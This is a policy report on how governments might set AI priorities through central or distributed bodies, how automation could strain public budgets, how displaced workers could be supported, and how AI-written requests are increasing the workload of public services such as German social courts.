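# Centralised and distributed institutions for setting AI priorities

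## What it means to set priorities for AI outcomes

Setting priorities for AI outcomes means deciding which benefits of artificial intelligence to pursue first, who pays for them and which harms to prevent. Ministers, research funders and international organisations already make such decisions, mostly without using the term. They disagree about whether one central authority should make them or many separate bodies should each decide for their own area.

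Suppose a country has 1 billion dollars and 100 million hours of chip time to spend on public-interest AI next year. It has to divide them among four purposes: software that helps doctors diagnose disease, tutoring systems for schools, systems that process welfare claims, and defence against misuse of AI, such as automated fraud or cyberattacks. Both amounts are fixed for the year, so the team testing for misuse cannot use any chip time that goes to training a diagnostic model. The purposes also differ in what they need. Diagnosis may need a lot of computing early on, whereas benefit processing probably needs money for staff who can connect new software to old records. One minister could divide everything, or the health service, the schools, the benefits agency and the security service could each run a share, though somebody would still have to set the size of the shares.

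### Priorities and rules

An outcome priority is a decision that one result of AI should get money, computing power, staff or legal attention before another. A minister who announces that AI should improve health, education, welfare and security has not set a priority, because the minister has not said what should get less. The *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government's plan for the country's public computing power, gives priority to large, ambitious research programmes over small projects, under the heading "Big bets over small wins".

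A priority differs from a safety rule, which is a condition that a project must meet whatever its rank. Suppose the country forbids hospitals to use a diagnostic system until a clinical trial has shown that its error rate is acceptably low. That rule holds whether diagnosis gets 60 per cent of the budget or 5 per cent. A priority also differs from a technical standard, which specifies how to build, describe or measure something. A common file format for medical scans helps hospitals, but it does not determine how much to spend on them. Ethical principles are usually too general to settle a budget. Supporters of tutoring and supporters of benefit processing can both appeal to fairness, the first by pointing to children whose parents cannot afford a private tutor, and the second by pointing to claimants who wait months for a decision.

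Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, which lists six tasks for any government that wants to govern AI. Finding opportunities and steering AI toward public goods is one task, separate from mitigating harm and from blocking bad actors. The other three are keeping human control over new capabilities, building a skilled workforce and strengthening democratic institutions. Allen and colleagues argue that most AI governance reacts to risks and neglects investment in public goods.

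That division is useful, but it does not quite match the one between priorities and rules. Defence against misuse is meant to prevent harm, yet in the example it competes with tutoring for the same chips. A ban on AI-generated fraud is a rule, but hiring forty investigators to enforce it sets a priority, because their salaries could have paid for something else. Even the trial that the safety rule requires takes up doctors' time. A decision sets a priority if it uses up something that another purpose could have had, and many decisions that officials present as pure safety measures do this too.

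### How a priority takes effect

A ranking of priorities changes little until somebody uses a policy instrument to carry it out. The main instruments are funding, computing power, procurement (what the state buys and from whom), targets and law.

The Genesis Mission, an American programme to apply AI to science, shows that a list of priorities can leave open how they will be funded and which comes first. In November 2025 a White House executive order gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to name at least 20 challenges of national importance, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The U.S. Department of Energy announced 26 on 12 February 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* covers manufacturing, the construction of buildings and the supply of critical minerals, among other subjects. The order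 committed no funding, as the physics organisation AIP pointed out, but it directed the White House science adviser to work with research agencies on grants and prizes. The department also still has to rank the 26 challenges when two teams want the same machine.

*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, quotes the programme's aim to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" and urges the department to offer measurable outcomes. The advice seems right. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so nobody could be sure that the programme had missed its aim. A target to cut the typical wait for a benefit decision from 60 days to 20 is much less ambitious, but officials could check it every month.

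Procurement sets priorities less openly. The UK government plans to buy from a range of hardware suppliers and to reserve part of its public AI capacity for novel chips and software, so its purchases support particular kinds of technology as well as providing computing power. Law can override all the other instruments. If the imaginary country's parliament gave every claimant a right to a benefit decision within 30 days, the benefits agency would have to find the staff and chip time, even if the minister had ranked its work last.

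### Finding facts, choosing aims, allocating and enforcing

Setting priorities for AI involves four functions. The first is finding facts, such as how accurate the diagnostic software is, how long claimants wait, and how much damage an attack could do. The second is choosing aims, a value judgement that the facts inform but do not settle. The third is allocation, or dividing money and chip time among projects. The fourth is enforcement, which means checking that recipients do what they promised and taking resources away if they don't.

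In practice, different bodies often carry out these functions. A British case close to the running example is UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals. UKRI is the country's main public research funder, and the AIRR, or AI Research Resource, is a publicly funded pool of AI supercomputers. The call offered no money, but a total of 8 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). Applicants could ask for between 200,000 and 1 million hours over six months, so there was enough for between 8 and 40 projects.

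Central government had already chosen the aims through its strategy for AI in science: materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and automated scientific discovery. Two independent experts review each application and judge questions of fact and quality. Applications then fall into three tiers. Those in the top tier get hours first, those in the middle tier get what remains, and the funder uses partial randomisation when it has more good applications than hours. By doing so, the funder acknowledges that expert review can separate strong proposals from weak ones but cannot rank all the strong ones. A joint team from UKRI and the science ministry makes the final allocation, and the two bodies may pause anyone's access when an urgent national need arises.

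In September 2025, the White House set priorities for federal research money and left agencies to spend it. Its memo, summarised in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025), told them to concentrate it on AI, quantum science, nuclear energy, biotechnology and a few other fields.

An argument for centralising one function is often a poor argument for centralising another. It may well be wasteful for four agencies to test the same AI model separately, but it doesn't follow that the body running a single test should also decide how much funding schools get.

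### Centralised, distributed and the terms in between

An arrangement is centralised to the extent that one body holds authority over a set of decisions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) treat international centralisation as a spectrum of how far a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. In a distributed arrangement, several bodies each decide for their own area, members or field, and none can overrule all the others.

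Delegation can look like distribution, but a central body can take back a decision it has delegated. The UK government divides AIRR capacity into a track for general use, a track for research on national missions, and dedicated tracks for two government units. These are the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each unit decides how to allocate its own capacity, but central government granted those shares and can presumably take them back. In the running example, a finance minister who lets the health service spend a quarter of the budget freely has delegated a decision. The arrangement would be distributed if the constitution gave the provinces control of hospitals and schools and the minister could not take that control away.

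A polycentric arrangement is a distributed one whose overlapping centres adjust to one another under some shared rules. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, brought the term into the study of government in a 1961 article. They wrote of "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other", in a passage that Nordman quotes. Those centres form a system to the extent that they compete, sign contracts, cooperate or turn to some common means of settling disputes. If the provinces chose their own tutoring software and ignored each other, the arrangement would be distributed but not polycentric. It would become polycentric if they published their test results in a common format and accepted a tribunal's ruling on who pays for pupils who move.

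Scholars of international relations also use the word "fragmented". Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, follow earlier work in describing many policy fields as a "patchwork" of international institutions that differ in character. Cihon and colleagues add that the institutions differ in scope, membership and often rules. A patchwork may work tolerably well, even though "fragmented" sounds like a criticism. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the idea and stressed the legal inconsistencies that result, since negotiators rarely coordinate one institution's rules closely with another's.

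Trade is relatively centralised, with most of its global rules under the World Trade Organization. Environmental protection is more distributed, with more than 1,300 international treaties by Biermann and Kim's count in *Architectures of Earth System Governance*. *The emergent network structure of the multilateral environmental agreement system*, a network analysis, suggests that these agreements have nevertheless developed into an interlocking system and become less fragmented over time. Whether separate bodies adjust to one another has to be established case by case, because their formal structure doesn't show it.

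The choice between centralised and distributed institutions arises both within states and between them. Within a state, a cabinet or parliament can usually overrule an agency if it is willing to accept the political consequences. The United States nonetheless divides control of its public AI research resource, NAIRR, among several agencies. The National Science Foundation leads the work on data, models and classrooms, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead the work on secure research. Between states, no body has a parliament's power to overrule, so cooperation depends on governments agreeing to it. Britain, for example, gets access to European supercomputers through its membership of the EuroHPC partnership. A government can choose differently at each level, for example by running its whole AI budget from one office while refusing any foreign body a say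 in it.

### The years before transformative AI

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define transformative AI as AI able to do virtually all economically valuable work. This includes physical work, so a system that could do every office job but no plumbing would not qualify. They also distinguish a preparatory stage, before machines displace most labour, when the share of national income that goes to workers may fall even though people still do much of the work. Governments that rely on wage taxes could then lose revenue just as more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood do not regard this as certain, since demand for some human-made goods and services may hold up.

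A second reason to treat these years separately is that as long as AI can do only part of a job, people and organisations have to do the rest, and their capacity is limited. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the pace of progress in capability will. In medicine, for example, they argue that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make the trials faster. The same reasoning applies to the budget. Diagnostic software that finds twice as many early cancers helps few patients if hospitals have no surgeons free to operate, so a sensible priority for diagnosis would include money for surgery. Transformative AI would loosen that constraint and might change the ranking of priorities. Others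 expect superintelligent systems to remove such bottlenecks. If they are right, the preparatory period will be short, and governments will have little time to correct a bad first allocation.

AI in late 2026 is well short of the definition but advancing quickly. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 model can work on ambiguous problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate AI agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 41.3 per cent for the model, against 17.9 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects, and the index excludes physical work.

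AI use has spread faster than its measurable effects. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had passed that number by July 2026. In early December, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from the Chinese outlet DoNews, relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who pay. Most of this activity lies outside any public budget. The UK government expects its own machines to make up only a small share of the country's computing capacity, so even a powerful central office for public AI spending would directly control rather little.

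*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that businesses had seen less change. Some 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The survey dates from early 2026, before the models described above. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent on average over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

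## How automation could strain public budgets

Automation can make a country richer and still leave its government short of money. Most rich countries take a larger share of wages in tax than of profits, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy when income moves from workers to owners of capital. These countries also use taxes to fund hospitals, schools and care, which depend on human labour that may become more expensive as other industries automate. Economists disagree about whether growth from AI would outweigh these effects, and much of the disagreement is over what governments would choose to spend.

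### The arithmetic of the deficit

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from an identity that holds for any government. They measure everything as a share of value added, which is roughly what a country produces in a year:

b = E − wL − k(1 − L) − c(1 − E) − r

Here b is the deficit before interest payments, E is spending on public services, and L is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest, 1 − L, goes to owners of capital. The tax rates on wages, capital income and private consumption are w, k and c, and r is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending.

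Suppose an economy produces 1,000 billion dollars, with 60 per cent going to workers and the rest to capital, and the state taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. The state collects 240 billion from labour and 80 billion from capital, a total of 320 billion. If the labour share falls to 55 per cent and output stays the same, it collects 220 billion and 90 billion, a total of 310 billion. Revenue therefore falls by 10 billion dollars, or 1 per cent of output. This loss equals the fall in the labour share multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates (here 5 percentage points × 0.2), so it would be zero if the rates were equal.

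Automation would presumably also make the economy grow. With 12 per cent growth, 31 per cent of value added comes to about 347 billion, which is more than the state collected at the start. Whether the state runs a surplus or a deficit then depends on how much it spends. If it keeps spending at the earlier level of 320 billion, it has a surplus of 27 billion. If its spending grows with the economy, to 358 billion, it has a deficit of 11 billion.

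### A model of the European Union

To quantify this, Bastani and colleagues divide the EU economy into two sectors. The public-service sector covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work, and the market sector covers everything else. Both sectors produce by carrying out many small tasks. Capital, which includes software, can do some of these tasks more cheaply than people can, and AI increases the number of tasks that capital can do.

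The starting values use 2023 data for all 27 member states. Workers received 46 per cent of value added in the market sector and 78 per cent in public services. Governments took 37.0 per cent of labour income and 19.6 per cent of capital income. In the benchmark scenario, capital takes over a further 5 per cent of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and automating a task initially saves a fifth of its cost. These assumptions illustrate size and are not forecasts. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that the labour share in companies worldwide fell by about five points between 1975 and 2012, so the benchmark is equivalent to nearly four decades of earlier change.

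In this model, public services become more expensive relative to other goods and services because wages rise. Firms that save money by automating compete for workers, so a hospital has to match their higher pay even though software does less of its work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who expected in 1967 that city budgets would keep rising because productivity is hard to raise in teaching and nursing.

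The deficit then depends on how the government responds. If it provides as much education and health care as households would want at the new costs, output grows by 12.3 per cent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added. Of this rise, 0.79 points come from the lower labour share and only 0.09 from higher spending on services relative to the economy (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). Baumol's effect is small because the model's equations imply that the cost of a unit of public services rises by only about 1.5 per cent relative to market goods. The larger problem is that the tax base shrinks relative to the economy while public services keep their share of it.

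If the government instead holds services fixed, with the same number of school places, hospital treatments and care hours, output grows by 14 per cent and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. The labour share still drops, which reduces revenue by 0.91 points. But the cost of these services falls by about two points as a share of the larger economy, which more than offsets the lost revenue.

At the break-even point between these cases, public services can grow by 7.3 per cent in real terms without raising the deficit, but households would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent. The model cannot determine whether to close that gap with higher taxes, leave it to private clinics and tutors, or let people go without, because that is a choice of priorities.

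Bastani and colleagues find that hospitals and schools would not avoid the squeeze by automating faster. When public services automate as fast as the market sector, the deficit under the demand-led rule rises by 0.92 points, slightly more than when they automate more slowly, because the labour share then falls further in hospitals too. A narrower gap between tax rates does more to limit the rise. The gap is 29 points in Slovakia and 7 points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the benchmark deficit rises more than three times as much in Slovakia as in those two countries.

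The model's most serious omission is unemployment. It assumes a fixed workforce in which everyone has a job, so a worker whose tasks go to a machine moves straight to other work and keeps paying tax. For example, if software replaces a worker who earns 50,000 dollars a year and pays 40 per cent in tax, and the firm keeps the whole salary as profit taxed at 20 per cent, the state collects 10,000 dollars instead of 20,000. If the worker stays unemployed and receives 20,000 dollars in benefits, the state's loss rises from 10,000 to 30,000 dollars.

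Bastani and colleagues also assume that cash benefits, including pensions, grow as fast as the economy, which could make their result too pessimistic. If governments tied benefits to prices or wages, both of which grow more slowly than output in the model, the savings would exceed the rise in the deficit in every EU-wide scenario. Pensioners would then fund the adjustment, as their incomes would fall behind everyone else's. Finally, the analysis compares the economy before and after automation but leaves out the years in between, when most of the hardship would probably occur.

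### Lost wages and federal revenue in the United States

Two publications from the American research institute RAND put job loss at the centre. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, examine a case in which AI displaces a tenth of the workforce and another in which it displaces everyone. A shorter brief followed in November, by Price, Martineau and Wenger (2026), *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*

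Estimates of how much federal revenue comes from taxing wages vary with what they count. The November brief attributes about two-thirds of revenue to taxes on labour, while an article by Korinek and Lockwood for Brookings gives about three quarters, using 2023 data. Price and Suresh report that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent in 2024, but that figure overstates the dependence on wages because individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. Even two-thirds, which seems the safest of the three estimates, is a large share.

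RAND's four scenarios combine two factors. The first is whether displaced workers find new jobs. The second is whether the firms that sell AI charge monopoly prices or competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the systems.

If firms can charge monopoly prices, most of the wages they no longer pay become profit. The government can tax that profit, but Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If new competitors instead use cheap AI to undercut existing firms and push prices down to cost, there would be little profit to tax, and corporate tax receipts would fall. Lower prices would help consumers and reduce the government's own purchasing costs, but the federal debt would stay the same in dollars while the revenue to service it shrank.

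New jobs would reduce the strain on budgets, but Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers found positions at similar pay. Revenue would fall most if the jobs did not come back and AI were sold at cost. As a rough estimate, if a tenth of labour income vanished and no taxable profit replaced it, a government that gets two-thirds of its revenue from labour would lose nearly 7 per cent of the total, before counting any resulting loss of sales. With full displacement, all of that two-thirds would be at risk.

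The loss from a tenth of jobs could be larger than 7 per cent, because Price, Martineau and Wenger expect AI to hit lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hardest, who pay a large share of income tax. They estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work. A change spread over that period would be easier to absorb than a sudden loss of the same size, since some workers would retire and younger ones would train for other work.

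### When growth eases the debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a much more favourable result for the same government. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projection that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. In their mildest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth outside farming and government by half a percentage point, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After three decades, GDP is 16 per cent higher than in the CBO's projection. Debt still rises, but to about 136 per cent of GDP, 39 points less than the CBO projects.

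Higher tax revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those 39 points. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates, and 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Spending lags partly because the law ties Social Security (public pension) benefits to prices for people who have already retired, so their benefits do not rise with faster growth. It also lags partly because of how the CBO makes projections. On the assumptions that Dynan and colleagues adopt, spending that Congress sets each year would fall from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056, although such spending has shown no downward trend in recent decades.

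They acknowledge that the improvement may be partly illusory, and judging by the figures, most of it could be. If Congress let spending rise in line with GDP, about 9 of the 39 points would remain. This matches the European result, though it was reached in a different way. Growth relieves the budget much more if public services and pensions take a smaller share of the richer economy. The two studies assume growth of a similar size, 12 per cent in one and 16 per cent in the other, so optimism about AI does not explain the difference between them.

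The other three scenarios add inequality, job loss and a shift of income to capital. In their summary of the work, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, Dynan and colleagues put the reduction in debt at 49 points in each. Debt falls further when all the gains go to the richest fifth of households, because those households pay about 26 per cent of their income in federal tax, against 21 per cent for all households. Adding job losses does not change the result, because the three economists assume that other workers make up the lost labour, perhaps by working longer hours. In the most drastic scenario, AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth, twice as much as in the others, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The economists estimate that the tax rate on capital income is more than 40 per cent below the rate on income generally, so doubling the boost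 to growth does not reduce debt further.

Dynan and colleagues and RAND differ largely over what happens to the best-paid workers. In their scenarios of rising inequality, Dynan and colleagues model something close to AI making a lawyer more productive and better paid, so the government collects more tax at a high rate. RAND models AI replacing the lawyer, so the government loses one of its biggest taxpayers. Both may happen, to different lawyers, and nobody can yet say in what proportion. RAND also allows for lost wages to reduce consumer spending and shrink the economy, whereas Dynan and colleagues assume that output does not fall.

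Other American estimates fall in between. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that an exceptional surge in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent within ten years. They list five ways to lose more than half of that gain: longer lives and so more pensions, a shift of income to capital, more people on income support, higher interest rates, and an arms race in military AI. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project up to 216 billion dollars in extra federal revenue by 2030 under rapid growth, though the same growth would once have raised more. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) illustrates why with the top federal tax rates: 37 per cent on wages, 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains and 21 per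 cent on corporate income.

The cost of helping displaced workers could matter just as much. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier study by the Yale Budget Lab found that annual productivity growth of 2.5 per cent would be enough to lower the debt ratio eventually. However, for AI to reverse the rise in debt completely, the government would have to withhold support from the workers AI displaced, which seems politically implausible if there are many of them.

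### Taxing consumption instead of wages

Korinek and Lockwood propose making consumption taxes the main source of government revenue in the first stage after the preparatory years, when machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. They prove that as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero.

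A consumption tax reaches people whom a wage tax misses. Someone who lives off $2 million in shares pays no wage tax but pays consumption tax on every purchase. In economic theory, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, because wages and existing wealth together pay for everything people will ever buy. Unlike an annual tax on the ordinary return to capital, it does not distort the choice between spending now and saving for later. Korinek and Lockwood would apply taxes on robot services, or on the units of text that AI models process, only to final consumers at this stage, because taxing business use would discourage investment.

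The objection to taxing consumption is that people who lose their jobs buy less. Price and Suresh note that most households rely on labour income to pay for what they consume, so mass displacement would shrink the tax bases of both labour and consumption. This is a serious problem in a slump, when lost wages reduce sales, but it is less damaging to the long-run argument, because somebody still receives the income from production in a highly automated economy. Korinek and Lockwood also pair their taxes with an equal payment to everyone, so a person with no wages and modest spending would get back more than they paid in.

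A consumption tax can still raise revenue too late, because wealthy owners can put off spending for decades while the government must pay benefits every month. Some owners also live abroad. Bastani and colleagues find that when foreigners finance the extra capital, the deficit rises even if the government holds services fixed, because income that leaves the country escapes its consumption tax. A small country that uses AI heavily but owns little of it would be badly placed to switch to consumption taxes on its own.

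Korinek and Lockwood allow a supporting role for taxes on capital income where people can easily evade a consumption tax. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposes any shift of taxation towards capital because it thinks this would weaken firms' incentive to invest and that the feared collapse of wages is unlikely. Strengthening existing consumption taxes seems a reasonable precaution under either view. EU countries could raise their value-added taxes. The United States has sales taxes in most states but no general federal equivalent, and creating one would take years.

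### Displacement so far

The evidence so far looks more like the mild scenarios than the severe ones. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on employment. American unemployment was 4.4 per cent, which is far from the loss of a tenth of all jobs. That figure comes from a 2026 study of automation risk, as reported by Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance.

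The unemployment rate could still miss much of automation's effect on workers. It leaves out people who stop looking for work, and it counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but waits tables as fully employed. The labour share of income may give earlier warning. ITIF stresses that the American share stayed largely between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change. Altiorem puts it at 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, about the lowest since 1947. The two figures may rest on different measures, since statisticians disagree about how to divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital, and a low share does not show that AI lowered it. But if the share has since left its old range, its stability until 2023 is less reassuring.

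Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, model three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point, which would be hard to detect. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Given the EU's gap between tax rates on labour and capital, that 15-point fall would lower tax revenue as a share of value added by about 2.6 points. An economy growing that fast would still bring in far more tax than before, so getting help quickly to people who had lost their livelihoods would be a bigger problem than total revenue.

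### Support for displaced workers

In the United States, that help would come first from unemployment insurance. The states run it under federal rules, and most pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. It generally does not cover the self-employed, people whose past earnings were too low or irregular, or people who have never had a job. A freelance translator who loses clients to AI usually cannot claim, and neither can a graduate who cannot find a first job. Monroe (2026), in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, urges policymakers to invest in support programmes before any disruption. States would struggle to fill the gaps alone, since fiscal rules require them to keep their operating budgets close to balance even when revenue falls.

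On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, the bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Many other recent bills would set up training programmes.

An automatic trigger has the advantage that Congress does not have to agree on anything during a crisis. But the unemployment rate may be the wrong trigger for AI. In the most drastic scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the unemployment rate rises by two percentage points while labour force participation falls by four. Many of the people who lost work would have stopped looking for it, so they would neither raise the unemployment rate nor qualify for the longer benefits.

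People also disagree about whether the government should try to establish that AI caused a job loss. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, proposed by senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would make employers report layoffs linked to AI. As of July 2026, it had been stuck in a Senate committee since November 2025, according to Columbia Gorge News. In the same report, Elmendorf argues for helping people who lose their jobs for any reason outside their control, because efforts to find the cause "are generally not very successful, and also not very relevant". His approach seems right for deciding who gets benefits. An employer that cuts staff after a merger, a bad year and the introduction of a new AI system could not honestly say which of the three was responsible. Better data on layoffs would still help distinguish the scenarios, even if no individual's payment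 depended on it.

Elmendorf would build on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. In 2021, its last full year, it served 107,454 workers with $633.6 million in funding, or about $5,900 per worker. Helping a tenth of America's 158 million non-farm workers at the same rate would cost roughly $93 billion a year. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with limited training and wage insurance, and expanding them if the need grows. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Litan estimates the cost of his own scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Any of these programmes could expand quickly only if the offices that check claims could handle many more claims.

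## How AI-written requests strain public services

Many public services stay within their capacity partly because it takes effort to apply, appeal or complain. AI chatbots remove much of that effort. More people then write to government, often at greater length, while the number of staff handling their requests stays the same. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this agentic flooding, which they define as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search.

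### How effort limits demand

Someone challenging a refused benefit has to find out whether the decision was wrong, write the appeal, collect documents and risk a second refusal. This effort discourages some people with weak cases, but also many with good cases who lack time, confidence or fluency in the language. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British civic technology charity mySociety, describes planning objections and information requests as rationed by effort in the same way. A chatbot can explain the rules and draft the letter. It may also offer to write a complaint for someone who had not thought of making one.

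Making requests slightly easier can greatly increase their number. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study finding that an app for requesting city services in Boston led to 33 per cent more reports.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 appeals a year and has enough staff to decide 1,100. If chatbots double the number of appeals to 2,000, the office ends the year with 900 undecided, which is about ten months' work. If the number stays at 1,000 but each appeal takes 50% longer to read, the same staff can decide only 733, leaving 267 undecided. A limit on appeals per person might reduce the number of appeals, but it would not make them shorter.

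Some governments also budget on the assumption that many eligible people will not claim benefits. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the UK Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit forecasts on past take-up rates. If AI helps more eligible people claim, benefit spending will rise along with the workload, on top of any tax revenue lost to automation.

### Eighty-four suspected cases

To find out whether AI-written requests are already flooding public services, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and public consultations. An AI model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. AI models then researched and reviewed nearly all of them in repeated rounds, and a human reviewer decided which to include.

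To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of using the service, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Fewer than one in 25 of those considered qualified, leaving 84 cases from 11 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services had the most cases (19), followed by regulatory complaints (10) and benefits (9).

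Requests had become more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87 per cent of cases, people used a chatbot to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort, then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents that work through government websites on their own. Officials might not notice such agents, though, because a form that an agent has filled in may look like any other, whereas a judge can often recognise an AI-written letter.

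Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their 84 cases do not show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. They searched for services with a suspected problem and did not count those without one. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and in some of these the rise began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. This seems too strong, because officials read the same news and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The paper's evidence that requests have become more complex is better, since staff can see when a letter runs to hundreds of pages or cites a law that does not exist.

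The share of American lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025, according to a study of millions of court records reported by Futurism. The researchers think chatbots are the likely cause.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, publish unusually detailed figures. Claimants rarely pay anything and do not need a lawyer. Those who cannot wait for a full hearing can apply for an urgent provisional ruling. Urgent applications rose by 47 per cent nationwide in 2025 and ordinary lawsuits by 10 per cent, according to a survey quoted in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026).

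Schmitz and colleagues write that some of these courts largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. But Neue Richter*innenvereinigung's *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by an association of judges, gives that figure only for urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia and attributes only part of the rise to AI. Ordinary lawsuits in that state rose by 9 per cent, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) lists 4,888 urgent applications for 2024, so a 55 per cent rise would bring them to about 7,600. The total caseload therefore grew by about 13 per cent, not 55. It was still far lower than in 2018, when the courts received 89,384 ordinary lawsuits.

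The courts nevertheless have a real problem, because they have fewer judges than they used to. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) puts new cases per judge across the state at 369 in 2025, up from 301 a year earlier and above the 355 of 2020, when more cases came in. At the Duisburg court, urgent applications rose from 705 to 1,080 and new cases of all kinds rose by 13.4 per cent to 10,850. Over the same period, the number of judges fell from the equivalent of 31.33 full-time posts to 29.43, and new cases per judge rose from 305.5 to 368.7. With the earlier number of judges, the figure would have been about 346, so roughly a third of the increase came from having fewer judges and two thirds from extra cases.

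The Duisburg court thinks AI played a major part in the jump in urgent applications, which began in the second half of the year. Many came from people without a lawyer, who use free chatbots to overcome a language barrier or because few lawyers specialise in social law. Their filings are often extremely long, and judges regularly find invented rulings in them. Even so, the backlog grew by only 4.4 per cent. The average lawsuit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8, but that average covers only finished cases, and the court finished 900 fewer than in 2024.

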